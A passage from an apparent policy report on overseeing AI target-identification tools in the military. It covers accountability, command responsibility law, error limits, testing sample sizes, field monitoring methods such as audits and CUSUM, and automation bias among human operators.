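For a unit, the more promising step is to have Responsible AI Officers at working level, with a clear route to the senior officer. The ministry found that this arrangement was a model for success in early examples, and noted that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had recommended the same approach. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* bases the role on the safety and mishap programmes that the American services already run. The officer would pass on new guidance, help colleagues understand AI, document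 system flaws and users' mistakes, and report incidents to a higher authority. CSET also wants operators in lethal operations to pass examinations for their role, and units to renew their certification regularly.

The comparison with mishap programmes is a good one because the services already know how to run them. But CSET's recommendation does not specify whether the officer could suspend a system. An officer who can only report may document the same error several times while the tool stays in use. The position also needs protected time, since a unit could easily give it to a junior officer who already has other duties.

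In *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, another CSET publication, Sweeney instead proposes embedding AI engineers in units to find and develop new applications quickly, with a senior leader for AI above them. These engineers would understand the tools better than a typical safety officer, but they would be judging their own work if they took over the monitoring. A unit with both engineers and a safety officer should therefore keep the two jobs separate.

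The Australian Army article on The Cove is about the moment of decision. It opens with a scenario in which a commander has 90 seconds to approve a strike that an ally's AI model has recommended, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The article has five draft procedures for units to adapt:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identity and the origin of its data, and the commander acknowledges each one before authorising the strike.
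- Someone with named authority flags a target if the training data are doubtful, an ally supplied them, or the model has recently changed. The strike can still go ahead, but with more documentation.
- A second person must approve strikes above a set threshold, such as a certain probability of harming civilians.
- The legal officer works through five questions, the first of which is whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI.
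- After a strike based on AI, the unit records the model, its confidence and the checks that people made, and higher headquarters reviews these records together.

These are one contributor's proposals, not Australian policy, and the article reports no trials of them. The first procedure takes little effort and would help with the vehicle-marking tool, because a commander who hears that the model changed yesterday has a reason to ask for another look. But confidence scores can stay high when a model is wrong, so hearing "point nine four" may reassure a commander more than it should. The legal officer's first question is a better safeguard. The five questions would be hard to fit into 30 seconds, so the unit would need to have practised them. The procedures cover individual strikes, so a unit would still need someone to notice if the model got worse over a month.

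### The responsibility gap

One objection to a table with seven roles is that a strike may still kill the wrong people even if everyone does their part, and each person can then blame someone else.

Philosophers discuss a version of this problem as the "responsibility gap". Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, started from the premise that a just war requires someone whom others can fairly hold responsible for each death. He then imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering, and considered who could be to blame:

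- The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But they may have warned buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong target, and a machine that learns from experience may do things they could neither predict nor control.
- The commander accepted a risk by using the weapon, much as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will miss. For Sparrow this becomes less fair as the machine's choice of targets becomes more its own.
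- The machine can't be responsible, because punishment requires something that can suffer.

He compared such machines to child soldiers, who can act on their own but cannot bear full moral responsibility for what they do. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

The argument is strongest for machines that are far more independent than the vehicle-marking tool, and Sparrow accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons. But he also applied the argument to people who rely on AI to make decisions, such as a fighter pilot whose display marks other aircraft as friend or foe. If the display is wrong, is the pilot to blame? An officer who orders a strike on a labelled vehicle is in a similar position.

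Sparrow's point about programmers also suggests part of an answer. If the makers disclose a limitation and someone uses the system anyway, that person takes on the responsibility. When a supplier documents that the tool fails in snow, it is much clearer who answers for using it in those conditions. If the supplier hid the failure, the supplier answers for that.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that blame for a failure in a complex automated system can fall wrongly on the nearest human operator. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in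 a critical tank, so the operators had to infer it, wrongly, from another tank. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident.

Elish's concern is the more pressing one for AI tools now in use, because an operator's name will be on nearly every record. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, relate it to "nominal human control", in which a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy and has little real influence. They work at Britain's defence science laboratory, though their paper is not ministry policy. They set out six conditions for real control, which a person can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

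- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action
- the means to change what the system does
- enough time to decide and act
- an accurate understanding of the situation
- an understanding of the system's state and the basis for its outputs
- the ability to predict how the system will behave.

Lavender is an Israeli system that helped produce lists of people to target in Gaza. Israeli personnel reportedly approved its recommendations after about 20 seconds, according to an account on The Cove. The Israel Defense Forces reject that reporting and describe Lavender as a database that supports human analysts. If the reports are right, those personnel barely met the third and fifth conditions, whatever their formal authority.

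Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* draws on military command to argue that any responsibility gap is avoidable, because it comes from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice and not from the technology. His model is the captain of a US Navy ship, who is responsible for a collision even if she was asleep, because her job includes building a crew that can act well without her. A commander who delegates work to a subordinate or a machine is still responsible for it. Logs can make a system's output traceable, but accountability still requires a person to answer for what happened. Filler argues that a commander also answers for refusing AI if a slower human method foreseeably kills more civilians.

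The comparison with a captain is limited because a captain can watch her officers, retrain them and remove them from duty, while a commander may receive an ally's model or a monthly update with no chance to inspect either. Filler would answer that a commander must not use a system that nobody can reliably understand in the circumstances. This is right in principle, but it assumes that the commander is free to refuse. An officer under orders to adopt each new model within 30 days may not have that choice, in which case the person who gave the order should answer for the result.

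The gap is real when the person who answers for a system lacks the power to control it, and an armed force can usually prevent that. Sharing duties among seven roles does little harm if each decision has one owner who meets most of the six conditions. In the example, the operator should answer for ignoring a visibly absurd label, but not for vehicles the tool never marked. The commander answers for using the tool in snow after a warning, and the programme office for installing an update without testing it. One proposal in the philosophical debate is that a senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a machine does. Someone would then always be answerable, but if that person had no means of preventing the harm, they would still be taking the blame for something they could not control.

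### What a commander must have known

Criminal responsibility is narrower than the responsibility of Filler's captain, since a navy can remove an officer from command without proving a crime. Under customary international law, commanders are criminally responsible for their subordinates' war crimes if they "knew, or had reason to know" about them and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures in their power. *Command responsibility and failure to act*, a paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, warns that a superior who fails to stay informed can also be responsible. This is not strict liability, because the law requires only the steps that were within the commander's power.

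The International Criminal Court uses a similar test for military commanders. According to Case Matrix Network's *International Criminal Law Guidelines*, they are liable if they knew or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" of the crimes. Prosecutors must prove more against civilian superiors. Under the *Rome Statute*, the treaty that created the court, these superiors must have known or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes. A civilian official who runs an AI programme could therefore escape liability where an officer would not. Britain and Australia are parties to the treaty, but the United States is not. Courts and scholars also disagree about how much information gives a commander "reason to know".

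These rules are hard to apply to AI. A 2016 judgment of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, reproduced by Case Matrix Network, sets out three elements: a superior and a subordinate, the superior's actual or imputed knowledge of a crime, and a failure to prevent or punish it. A model is not a subordinate in this sense, and its errors are not crimes. An operator who honestly relies on a wrong label has usually committed no war crime, so the commander may have no crime to answer for under this doctrine. The commander's own duty to take precautions in an attack still applies, as do military discipline and national law.

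The doctrine becomes relevant if people go on using a tool they know is unreliable. Suppose analysts keep passing on labels after repeated reports that the tool mistakes buses for troop carriers, and officers order strikes without caring whether the labels are right. Some of those strikes might be crimes, and a commander who had received the reports would struggle to claim ignorance. Disciplining the analysts later would not be enough, because the tribunal held that a superior who fails to prevent a crime "cannot make up for his failure to act by punishing the subordinates afterwards", in a passage that Case Matrix Network also quotes. According to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders*, commanders must make sure in advance that their forces know their obligations, and must report breaches as well as punish them.

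The emphasis on knowledge could tempt a commander to avoid error reports that might later be used as evidence in court. The "should have known" test reduces that temptation but doesn't remove it. A unit can reduce it further by documenting the third column of the table. The AI officer would send the commander the current model version, the latest results against ground truth and any open warnings, and the commander would sign for them with the date and time.

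## Setting limits and preparing alternatives before fielding

A commander who signs for the latest error rate needs to know what rate is too high. A unit should set this limit before first use, because agreeing on one gets harder once people depend on the system. If the vehicle-marking tool starts getting one mark in eight wrong during an operation, officers who want to keep it will find reasons to tolerate that rate. If a written limit already exists, they have to argue for changing it, and someone has to sign the change.

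### What to write down

The unit and the programme office need a short document that covers:

- the operating domain
- the acceptable error rate for each type of error
- the triggers
- the action each trigger requires, who takes it and how soon
- the alternative that takes over.

The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to define the operating context and explain it to operators and to whoever owns the risk. They must also limit the system, for example by place, time or function. For the vehicle-marking tool, the document could give exact dates, places and a camera model, which an operator can check without help from an engineer. Teams must decide in advance how the system should respond to inputs outside its design, and show that it responds that way. The ministry accepts that nobody can guarantee error-free behaviour even inside the domain, so the document also needs error rates.

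In the American toolkit, CDAO asks teams how they will measure and handle different types of error, and whether the error rates still apply in unusual cases.

American rules on triggers are firmer. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires programme managers to write down the criteria that will trigger new testing and reporting after fielding. Test organisations must also support ways to "revert to prior versions or safer modes" if performance becomes a problem. The manual is compulsory for systems bought through the department's acquisition system, which would probably include the vehicle-marking tool. Hegseth's waiver board can apparently set it aside, however. The criteria also trigger a test that may take weeks, and the unit still has to decide what its analysts will use in the meantime.

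### The figures in the example

The following figures are invented. The vehicle-marking tool, now in version 3, makes 1,000 marks a day. At acceptance, 5% of its marks were wrong, and the unit set a limit of 10%. The programme office keeps version 2 in reserve. That version got 7% wrong when testers tried it in the summer farmland where the unit used to operate. A human team working without the tool gets 4% wrong but can make only 200 marks a day.

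| Option | Share wrong | Marks a day | Correct marks a day | Wrong marks a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3 at acceptance | 5% | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Version 3 at its limit | 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Version 2 in the old terrain | 7% | 1,000 | 930 | 70 |
| Human team | 4% | 200 | 192 | 8 |

The table assumes that version 2 would make as many marks as version 3. A wrong mark is a false identification, such as a tractor labeled as military. The figures do not include vehicles that the tool missed.

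### False identifications and misses

Testers usually measure these two errors separately. Precision is the share of the tool's marks that are correct, and recall is the share of the real vehicles that it finds. Version 3 has a precision of 95%, but its recall could still be low, because a tool could reach that precision by marking only the most obvious vehicles and missing half of the others. The unit therefore also needs a limit on misses.

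The right balance between false identifications and misses depends on how harmful each error is. Suppose a false identification does harm F, a miss does harm M, and the probability that an object is a military vehicle is p. The expected harm is (1 − p) × F if the tool marks the object and p × M if it doesn't, so the tool should mark the object when p is greater than F / (F + M). If a false identification is nine times as harmful as a miss, the tool should mark only objects that are more than 90% likely to be military vehicles. The threshold falls to 25% if a miss is three times as harmful as a false identification.

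The harm from each kind of error depends on how the unit uses the marks. If an analyst checks every marked image before anyone acts on it, a false identification wastes a minute, while a missed vehicle might ambush a convoy. If the marks go straight onto a list of possible targets, a false identification could kill the passengers on a bus. The tool then needs a much stricter limit on false identifications. A unit that changes how it uses the marks should therefore set its limits again. The formula also works only if the probabilities put into it are accurate, and the tool's confidence scores may not be.

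A 10% limit on wrong marks only determines when the tool has become too unreliable to be a useful starting point for verifying targets. The legal duty to verify each target still applies, so the limit does not permit 10% of strikes to hit the wrong thing.

The share of wrong marks can also rise while the tool stays the same. Suppose half of the enemy's vehicles leave the area but the tractors remain. Version 3 would then make about 475 correct marks and 50 wrong ones, so 9.5% of its marks would be wrong, which is close to the limit. Analysts would have more reason to doubt each mark, but retraining the model would be the wrong response.

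A limit also has to allow for chance. If someone checks 100 of the tool's marks each day and the true error rate stays at 5%, the daily error rate will exceed 10% on only about one day in 90, but it will exceed 6% on nearly one day in four. A 6% limit would therefore cause so many false alarms that people would soon ignore them.

### Globally At Least Equivalent

A common way to set a limit is to compare the system with what it replaces. Under JSP 936, teams whose AI replaces or supplements an existing process, including human decision-making, must consider whether the old performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, the UK Ministry of Defence suggests it may be appropriate to show that performance is "Globally At Least Equivalent", or GALE. The ministry also allows teams to argue that the AI carries no greater risk than the technology or people it replaces.

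The published directive does not explain GALE any further. Part 2 might, but it was not available to the public in 2025, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from an AI ethics tool created with the ministry's science laboratory.

French transport law has a principle with the same name, *globalement au moins équivalent*. The British directive does not cite the French version, which is much more detailed. STRMTG, the French state's technical service for ropeways and guided transport, explains how to apply it to driverless road transport in its *Guide d’application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025). "Globally" means that a strength elsewhere in the system, or an operating rule, can offset a weakness in one part if the team justifies it. "Equivalent" means that safety must not fall below the level of comparable existing systems, taking account of improvements in good practice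 since they were designed.

The French rules require a reference system that has run for at least two years with a good record, doing a comparable job in comparable conditions. A system with known safety problems can't serve as the reference, since matching it would prove little. If nothing comparable exists, the team has to do a detailed risk analysis instead. Teams also cannot count safety gains from travellers giving up ordinary road transport. By the same reasoning, a military programme should not count the lives that a shorter war might save.

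In the example, whether Version 3 passes depends on what the unit compares. It fails on error rate, because it gets a slightly larger share of marks wrong than the human team. It makes 42 more wrong marks a day, but also 758 more correct ones. Soldiers benefit from the extra vehicles found, while civilians near a wrongly marked bus bear the risk, so the unit should not accept the argument that the extra correct marks outweigh the errors "globally". It should apply the test to each type of error separately and not let better detection excuse greater danger to civilians. An operating rule, such as having a person check each mark before it reaches a target list, can still bring Version 3 up to the human team's standard.

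### Measuring the human baseline

All of these comparisons require a measured error rate for people. In a guidebook on testing autonomous systems, the US Department of Defense (2025) recommends using human performance standards as a baseline. It warns that relevant standards may not exist, and that some are subjective enough to need an expert's interpretation. Its tools for this work were still in development. The guidebook covers systems that act physically and excludes decision aids, but a unit using a decision aid has the same problem.

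If nobody has measured the baseline, people will assume whatever supports their case. A supplier may assume that tired analysts make many mistakes, while the analysts may remember doing better than they did. To measure it, the unit could give its analysts footage for which it already has ground truth, and count both false identifications and misses. The footage should cover the same conditions as the tool's test, and the analysts should work shifts of normal length under normal time pressure. They should not choose which footage to examine, because if the human team reached its 4% by picking the 200 clearest images each day, that figure can't be compared with the tool's 5% on everything.

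Analysts' performance without the tool should be measured before the tool arrives. After a year of relying on it, they may be out of practice, and a baseline taken then would make the tool look better than it is.

### Error budgets

In *Helping Humans and Computers Fight Together* (2021), Marianne Bellotti, an engineer at a defence software company, applies the error budget, an idea from large technology firms, to military use. The budget measures how many errors can occur in a given period before the mission is in danger. An error rate does not show how much harm the errors do to an operation. Bellotti notes that 90% accuracy sounds impressive but means 10 mistakes in every 100 cases, which would be disastrous in a missile attack. She argues that if the technology now makes more errors than the mission can tolerate, the unit should not use AI for that mission.

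At its 10% limit, version 3 would make 100 wrong marks a day. Suppose analysts can catch no more than that. If the unit then receives more drones and the tool makes 2,000 marks a day, a 10% error rate would produce 200 wrong marks a day, twice as many as analysts can catch, even though the tool is still within its limit. The unit therefore needs a limit on the number of errors as well as on the rate.

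A weekly error budget can hide a very bad day, so the unit also needs a daily limit. Six normal days use up 300 of the 700 errors, which leaves room for 400 wrong marks on the seventh, or 40% of that day's marks. Some errors, such as labeling an ambulance as military, should lead to a review after a single confirmed case, however good the week has been.

Bellotti also argues that too few errors can be dangerous, because the people around a very reliable system drop their checks and backups. Google deliberately caused faults in some of its internal services for this reason. A military unit could get a similar benefit more safely by switching the tool off for planned exercises.

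### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose a supplier states that its tool is wrong less than 1% of the time and that it made no mistakes in 50 trials. Those trials show only that the error rate is probably below about 6%. If the true error rate is p, the probability of n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. Unless n is small, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Showing a rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 trials with no errors, or about 475 with one error.

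Thirty trials without an error would be enough to show that version 3 is below its 10% limit. But a tool that gets 5% wrong has only about a one in five chance of passing that test, so testers would need a larger sample that allows for some errors. Comparing two versions takes far more data, with about 2,200 checked marks needed from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 5% and 7%. Many units won't have that many, and they should then give little weight to small differences between versions. The example treats its percentages as exact only to keep the arithmetic simple.

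The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred consecutive video frames of the same parked truck are closer to one trial than to 300. According to the US Department of Defense, repeating a test in identical conditions shows how much a system varies, but not how it performs in other conditions. The department estimates that an autonomous system could meet billions or trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, background and enemy action. Nobody can test them all, so testers have to choose the ones that matter most. A unit that wants to show an error rate below 1% in summer and winter, in both fields and towns, needs about 300 error-free trials in each of the four combinations, or 1,200 in all.

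Even a large sample may miss rare and serious failures. In a separate guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the US Department of Defense (2025) explains that very small changes in input can produce sharply different outputs from some models. Average and worst-case performance therefore usually need separate tests. Random sampling suits the average, but for the worst case testers should deliberately look for failures between the planned test conditions. For the vehicle-marking tool, they might try nets, decoys and unusual camera angles.

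### Do fixed limits suit language models?

One could reasonably object that this approach works for a tool with one task but not for a general-purpose language model. An officer might use the same model to summarise reports and compare plans. A summary can be accurate but leave out the most important fact, so testers may disagree about whether it counts as an error. The US Department of Defense describes the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy", partly because people use these models for tasks far from anything in their training. Its test manual excludes generative AI until test procedures mature.

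In *How to Keep Generative AI from Crashing in Combat*, Daniel Levinson (2025), a Space Force officer and former technology executive, proposes setting standards for each use. A small team would appoint one expert in its field to define success for each task, with measures such as factual accuracy and the rate of invented content. The expert would keep 20 to 50 test samples per task, rerun them periodically and whenever the model or prompt changes, and require a rollback if quality falls.

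Almost any unit could do this, and it answers much of the objection. A single error rate makes little sense for a general-purpose model, but a unit can set a limit for a specific task, such as "summarise this patrol report without inventing a unit". Such small samples prove little, however. A perfect score on 20 shows only that the error rate is probably below about 14%, and a perfect score on 50 that it is below about 6%. The test could therefore catch a model that has become much worse, but could not certify one for work where a 2% error rate would be unacceptable. The score will also become less informative if staff keep adjusting their prompts until the same 50 samples pass. For untested tasks, officers should treat the output as an unchecked draft and keep it out of targeting.

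### Connecting triggers to alternatives

The table below lists possible triggers for the vehicle-marking tool. These are also invented. The warning level is 7% because above this rate version 2 would look better, judging by the figures alone.

| Trigger | Required action | What the unit uses meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| More than 7% of a week's checked marks are wrong | Unit AI officer warns the commander and looks for the cause | Version 3 |
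| More than 10% of a day's checked marks are wrong | Commander decides that day what the unit will use | Human team for priority areas |
| The terrain, season or camera is outside the operating domain | Independent tester checks a sample from the new conditions | Version 3, but a person checks each mark before passing it on |
| The tool marks an ambulance or other protected vehicle | Operator reports it and the unit holds an error debrief | Version 3, with a second check on similar vehicles |
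| Nobody has checked marks against ground truth for a week | Commander treats the tool as over its limit | Human team for priority areas |

The last trigger is easy to forget. When the checks stop, reports of errors stop too, and the tool can appear to be doing well.

Each alternative needs its own entry in the document, with its error rate, test conditions, daily capacity and start-up time. Version 2's entry would show that its 7% error rate comes from the old terrain. The human team's entry would show that the team can handle only a fifth of the tool's daily marks, so the commander should decide in advance which roads or areas the team will cover first and who will warn the units that depend on the rest.

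## Monitoring performance in the field

A limit of 10% wrong marks is useful only if the unit can find out how many marks are wrong. Operators can rarely tell this from the screen, so someone has to collect evidence while the vehicle-marking tool is in use and compare it with the limit. Methods for doing this are immature even outside the armed forces. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology held three workshops on monitoring in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants were often unsure what to measure, how to measure it, and what to do after finding an anomaly.

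### What to watch

| Signal | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as image quality and camera settings | Snow, a new camera or a broken data feed, often within minutes | Decoys and other tricks that leave the images looking normal |
| Outputs, such as the number of marks and their confidence scores | A sudden change in what the tool reports | Whether the tool has changed or the enemy has |
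| Verified errors | How often the tool is wrong | Errors that nobody has checked |
| Analysts' acceptance and override rates | Whether analysts still question the marks | Whether their decisions are right |
| Records of who uses the marks, and for what | Uses that nobody approved | Marks that someone copies by hand into another system |
| Terrain, season, sensor and enemy behaviour | Whether the mission is still inside the operating domain | How much worse the tool has become outside it |

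Input checks are the quickest because they don't need ground truth. But *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of the field, points out that the changes they find may not affect performance. A replacement camera with slightly different colours could set off an alarm without adding any wrong marks. The unit should also check the age of any maps and databases it uses alongside the tool. According to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, outdated intelligence appears to have contributed to the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

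Override rates are hard to interpret on their own. If analysts accept nearly every mark, the tool may be excellent, or they may have stopped checking. The AI officer can compare the override rate with the error rate that audits find. If the tool makes 1,000 marks a day and 5% are wrong, analysts who check properly should reject about 50. If the error rate doubles and they still reject 50, at least 50 wrong marks a day are getting through.

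Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, recommend watching operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. They look for misuse, such as acting on a recommendation without understanding it, and for disuse, such as ignoring a system that has repeatedly been unhelpful. A commander should not turn acceptance rates into targets for individual analysts, who could meet a quota by rejecting marks at random.

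Misuse can also mean using the marks for a new purpose, as when a neighbouring unit starts putting them straight onto a target list. The AI officer could detect this by checking each week who has exported marks and asking how they used them.

Software can compare the date, location and camera model with the limits in the unit's document. Enemy behaviour is harder to check, and Larwood and colleagues accept that it can be hard to tell when a system is nearing the edge of its operating domain. The AI officer therefore needs regular reports from the intelligence officer on new nets, decoys and vehicle types.

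### Ground truth in war

In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) calls the time between a system's decision and when ground truth arrives a "blind period". In card fraud, it usually lasts days or weeks, until customers report payments they did not make. In war, it may last until troops reach the place in the image. If the image showed a vehicle that has driven away by then, nobody may ever find out what it was.

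The ground truth that units do get is also a biased sample. They learn most about the marks they act on, because they send a drone or a patrol to look again. They rarely follow up on marks that an analyst rejected or vehicles that the tool never marked. An error rate based only on struck targets would probably be too low, because people checked those marks more carefully than the rest before the strike.

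US forces used Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody inside or outside the programme can say how many of Maven's identifications in that campaign were correct. A classified evaluation may exist, but the Pentagon's operational test office, which might have carried it out, lost about half its staff in 2025.

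A unit has four main ways to get closer to ground truth.

In a random audit, an analyst re-examines a random sample of the tool's marks without seeing its confidence scores. An audit gives results the same day and includes marks that nobody acted on. Its main weakness is that the analyst can also be wrong. A decoy that fools the tool may fool a person looking at the same picture, so the analyst should use a sharper image or another source, such as radar or a report from troops, when one is available.

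In a battle damage assessment, analysts use images and reports to estimate what a strike hit and how much damage it did. This sometimes provides the best evidence available, such as a photograph of the wreck. But it covers only strikes, and it comes too late to save the passengers of a bus wrongly marked as a troop carrier. The explosion can also destroy the evidence, and analysts who expect to find a troop carrier may see one in ambiguous wreckage. The unit should use these assessments to correct its audit results but should not rely on them to measure the error rate.

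**Planted test cases.** The AI officer adds images with known contents to the normal flow. Running the same images through the tool every week shows whether an update has made it worse, but not whether the world has changed since the images were taken, so the officer has to keep adding recent ones. For formal testing, the US Department of Defense already requires a similar separate set of test data that includes unusual examples and grows over time, and that testers do not share with developers.

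Planted cases can also test the analysts. For example, the officer can mark a tractor as a troop carrier and see whether anyone objects. This is the only one of the four methods that directly measures how well people check, but it is dangerous if a false mark reaches a target list. The software must block planted marks from leaving the analysts' screens, and someone outside the team must keep a list of them.

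**Parallel human analysis.** A team examines some of the same footage without seeing the tool's marks, and the AI officer compares the results. If the team finds 192 real vehicles and the tool marked 144 of them, the tool's estimated recall is 75%. The true figure is probably lower, because both the team and the tool may miss a well-hidden vehicle. The method also keeps analysts in practice, but it takes far more of their time than an audit does.

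In 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps compared Maven with human analysts on the same task. Maven identified 60% of objects correctly and the analysts 84%, according to Kane and Chaudhry. These are the latest public figures, and they are too old to show how the current version performs, but they do show that a working headquarters can make this comparison.

A unit with few analysts could audit marks every day and run a parallel team on a few hours of footage each week. Planted cases could be less frequent, as long as the analysts can't predict them.

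These methods all work less well for systems that write plans or predict what an enemy will do. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, points out that people can in principle verify whether an object was an enemy vehicle, but may still disagree about a plan after the battle. The outcome doesn't show whether the plan was good, because the best available plan may fail and a badly reasoned one may succeed. A unit can still audit the facts in a plan, such as whether a bridge can carry the vehicles sent across it, but it should not present the result as a measure of the plan's quality.

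### Marked and unmarked images

An audit of the tool's marks shows how many are wrong but doesn't reveal the vehicles it missed, so the unit needs a separate audit of images without marks.

If half of the enemy's vehicles leave the area, the error rate among the tool's marks rises to about 9.5%, even though the tool is working as well as before. If the enemy covers half of them with nets, an audit of the marks gives the same 9.5%, but the tool is now missing hundreds of vehicles a day. Someone has to look at the unmarked images to find out whether nets are hiding vehicles.

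The AI officer can't solve this with one random sample of all the images, because unmarked images far outnumber marked ones. Suppose, again using invented figures, that the drones produce 50,000 unmarked images a day and 1,000 with one mark each. A random sample of 100 would contain only about two marked images, far too few to estimate how many marks are wrong.

The audit of unmarked images also has to be larger. If 1% of them contain a vehicle that the tool missed, the tool is missing 500 vehicles a day and finding only about two-thirds of the total. An auditor who examines 100 unmarked images a day will find one missed vehicle on average, and none on more than a third of days. If the misses double, the average rises only to two. With 1,000 images, the auditor would expect the count to rise from about 10 to 20, which is a much clearer difference.

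Most units can't examine 1,000 extra images every day, but they could spread the audit over a week, or take more of the sample from roads and places where other sources have reported vehicles. Those images will contain more vehicles than the rest, so the officer has to correct for this before estimating total misses.

### How long detection takes

Suppose the AI officer audits 100 random marks a day and raises an alarm if 10 or more are wrong. This alarm is slightly more sensitive than the trigger in the unit's document, which requires more than 10% to be wrong. If the true error rate is still 5%, the chance of an alarm on any day is 2.8%, so a false alarm comes about every 35 days. If the true rate has risen to 10%, the daily chance of an alarm is 55%. The officer then detects the rise in about 1.8 days on average (1 ÷ 0.55), and the tool makes about 180 wrong marks in that time.

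If the unit has time for only 20 audits a day, collecting 100 takes five days. Detection then takes about nine days, during which the tool makes about 900 wrong marks. The officer can't fix this by applying the same percentage to each day's 20 marks, because even at a true error rate of 5%, two or more of them would be wrong on about one day in four.

A cumulative test makes better use of a small sample because it carries evidence over from one day to the next. The best-known is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which Page introduced in 1954. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) adapts it to detect drift in image classifiers. The officer keeps a running score and updates it after each audited mark:

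Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln(p₁ / p₀))

Here p₀ is the probability of the audit's result if the tool is still performing normally, and p₁ is its probability at the error rate that the unit wants to detect. For a wrong mark these are 5% and 10%, so the score rises by ln(0.10 / 0.05), or 0.69. For a correct mark they are 95% and 90%, so the score falls by 0.054. If the scores are rescaled so that a correct mark subtracts 1 point, a wrong mark adds about 13. The score can't fall below zero, so a month of good results can't mask a rise in errors the following week.

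The score tends to rise when more than one mark in 14 is wrong. This rate, about 7%, is also the unit's warning level. The officer raises an alarm when the score reaches a set threshold. A lower threshold means faster detection but more false alarms.

| Test | Audits a day | Average time to detect a rise to 10% | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 errors in 100 marks | 100 | 1.8 days | 35 days |
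| CUSUM, alarm at 75 points | 100 | 1.6 days | 36 days |
| 10 errors in 100 marks | 20 | 9 days | 180 days |
| CUSUM, alarm at 75 points | 20 | 8 days | 180 days |
| CUSUM, alarm at 48 points | 20 | 4.5 days | 36 days |

When false alarms are equally frequent, CUSUM is only a little faster at detecting a rise to 10%. Most of the improvement in the last row comes from accepting a false alarm every 36 days instead of every 180. That is probably a good trade, since a false alarm requires a few hours of extra checking. CUSUM is much faster at detecting a severe failure. If the error rate jumped to 20%, it would reach 75 points after about 40 audited marks, which would take two days at 20 a day. An officer who waited for the full sample of 100 would need at least five days.

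CUSUM gives the shortest possible delay when the two probabilities are right, according to *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the method to invented content in language model output. If the probabilities are wrong, the score can accumulate noise. A unit that moves to new terrain, where 7% of marks are normally wrong, will therefore get frequent false alarms until it resets the test.

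All of these figures hold only if the auditor is always right. Suppose the auditor misjudges 4% of marks, calling some correct ones wrong and some wrong ones correct. A true error rate of 5% then looks like 8.6%, and the daily test gives a false alarm about every three days. The unit can prevent most of these false alarms by having a second analyst re-examine each mark that the auditor calls wrong, which would be only about nine marks a day.

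An average can also hide a local failure. If a tenth of the marks come from a town where 40% are wrong, and 5% are wrong everywhere else, the overall error rate is 8.5%. That is within the tool's limit, even though the tool is too unreliable to use in the town. The officer should therefore record the location, camera and type of vehicle for each audited mark, and take extra samples from any place that looks worse.

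### People as monitors

The analysts who use the tool all day are also supposed to catch its errors, but research suggests that people do this badly. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, concluded that humans are "very poor" at monitoring an automated system and intervening when it fails. He worked on the Patriot air defence system over more than 35 years and led the army's internal work on operators' vigilance after Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

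Hawley argued that people monitoring a system can't stay alert for long when nothing unusual happens, and that the system's good record makes them complacent. When something does go wrong, they need time to work out what is happening before they can act. A general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley also argued that a system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if the rules require human control.

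This is one expert's judgement, based on a single weapon and earlier research. Patriot crews also have much less time than image analysts, but an analyst who has approved 900 marks since morning has a similar problem with attention.

Experiments on automation bias give more exact results, though in artificial conditions. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

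People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make operators trust it more than they should. But the differences are small, and some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer wasn't always a mistake.

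Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer because of it in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. The researchers estimated that about 8% of cadets and 18% of the public would follow the advice when it was wrong.

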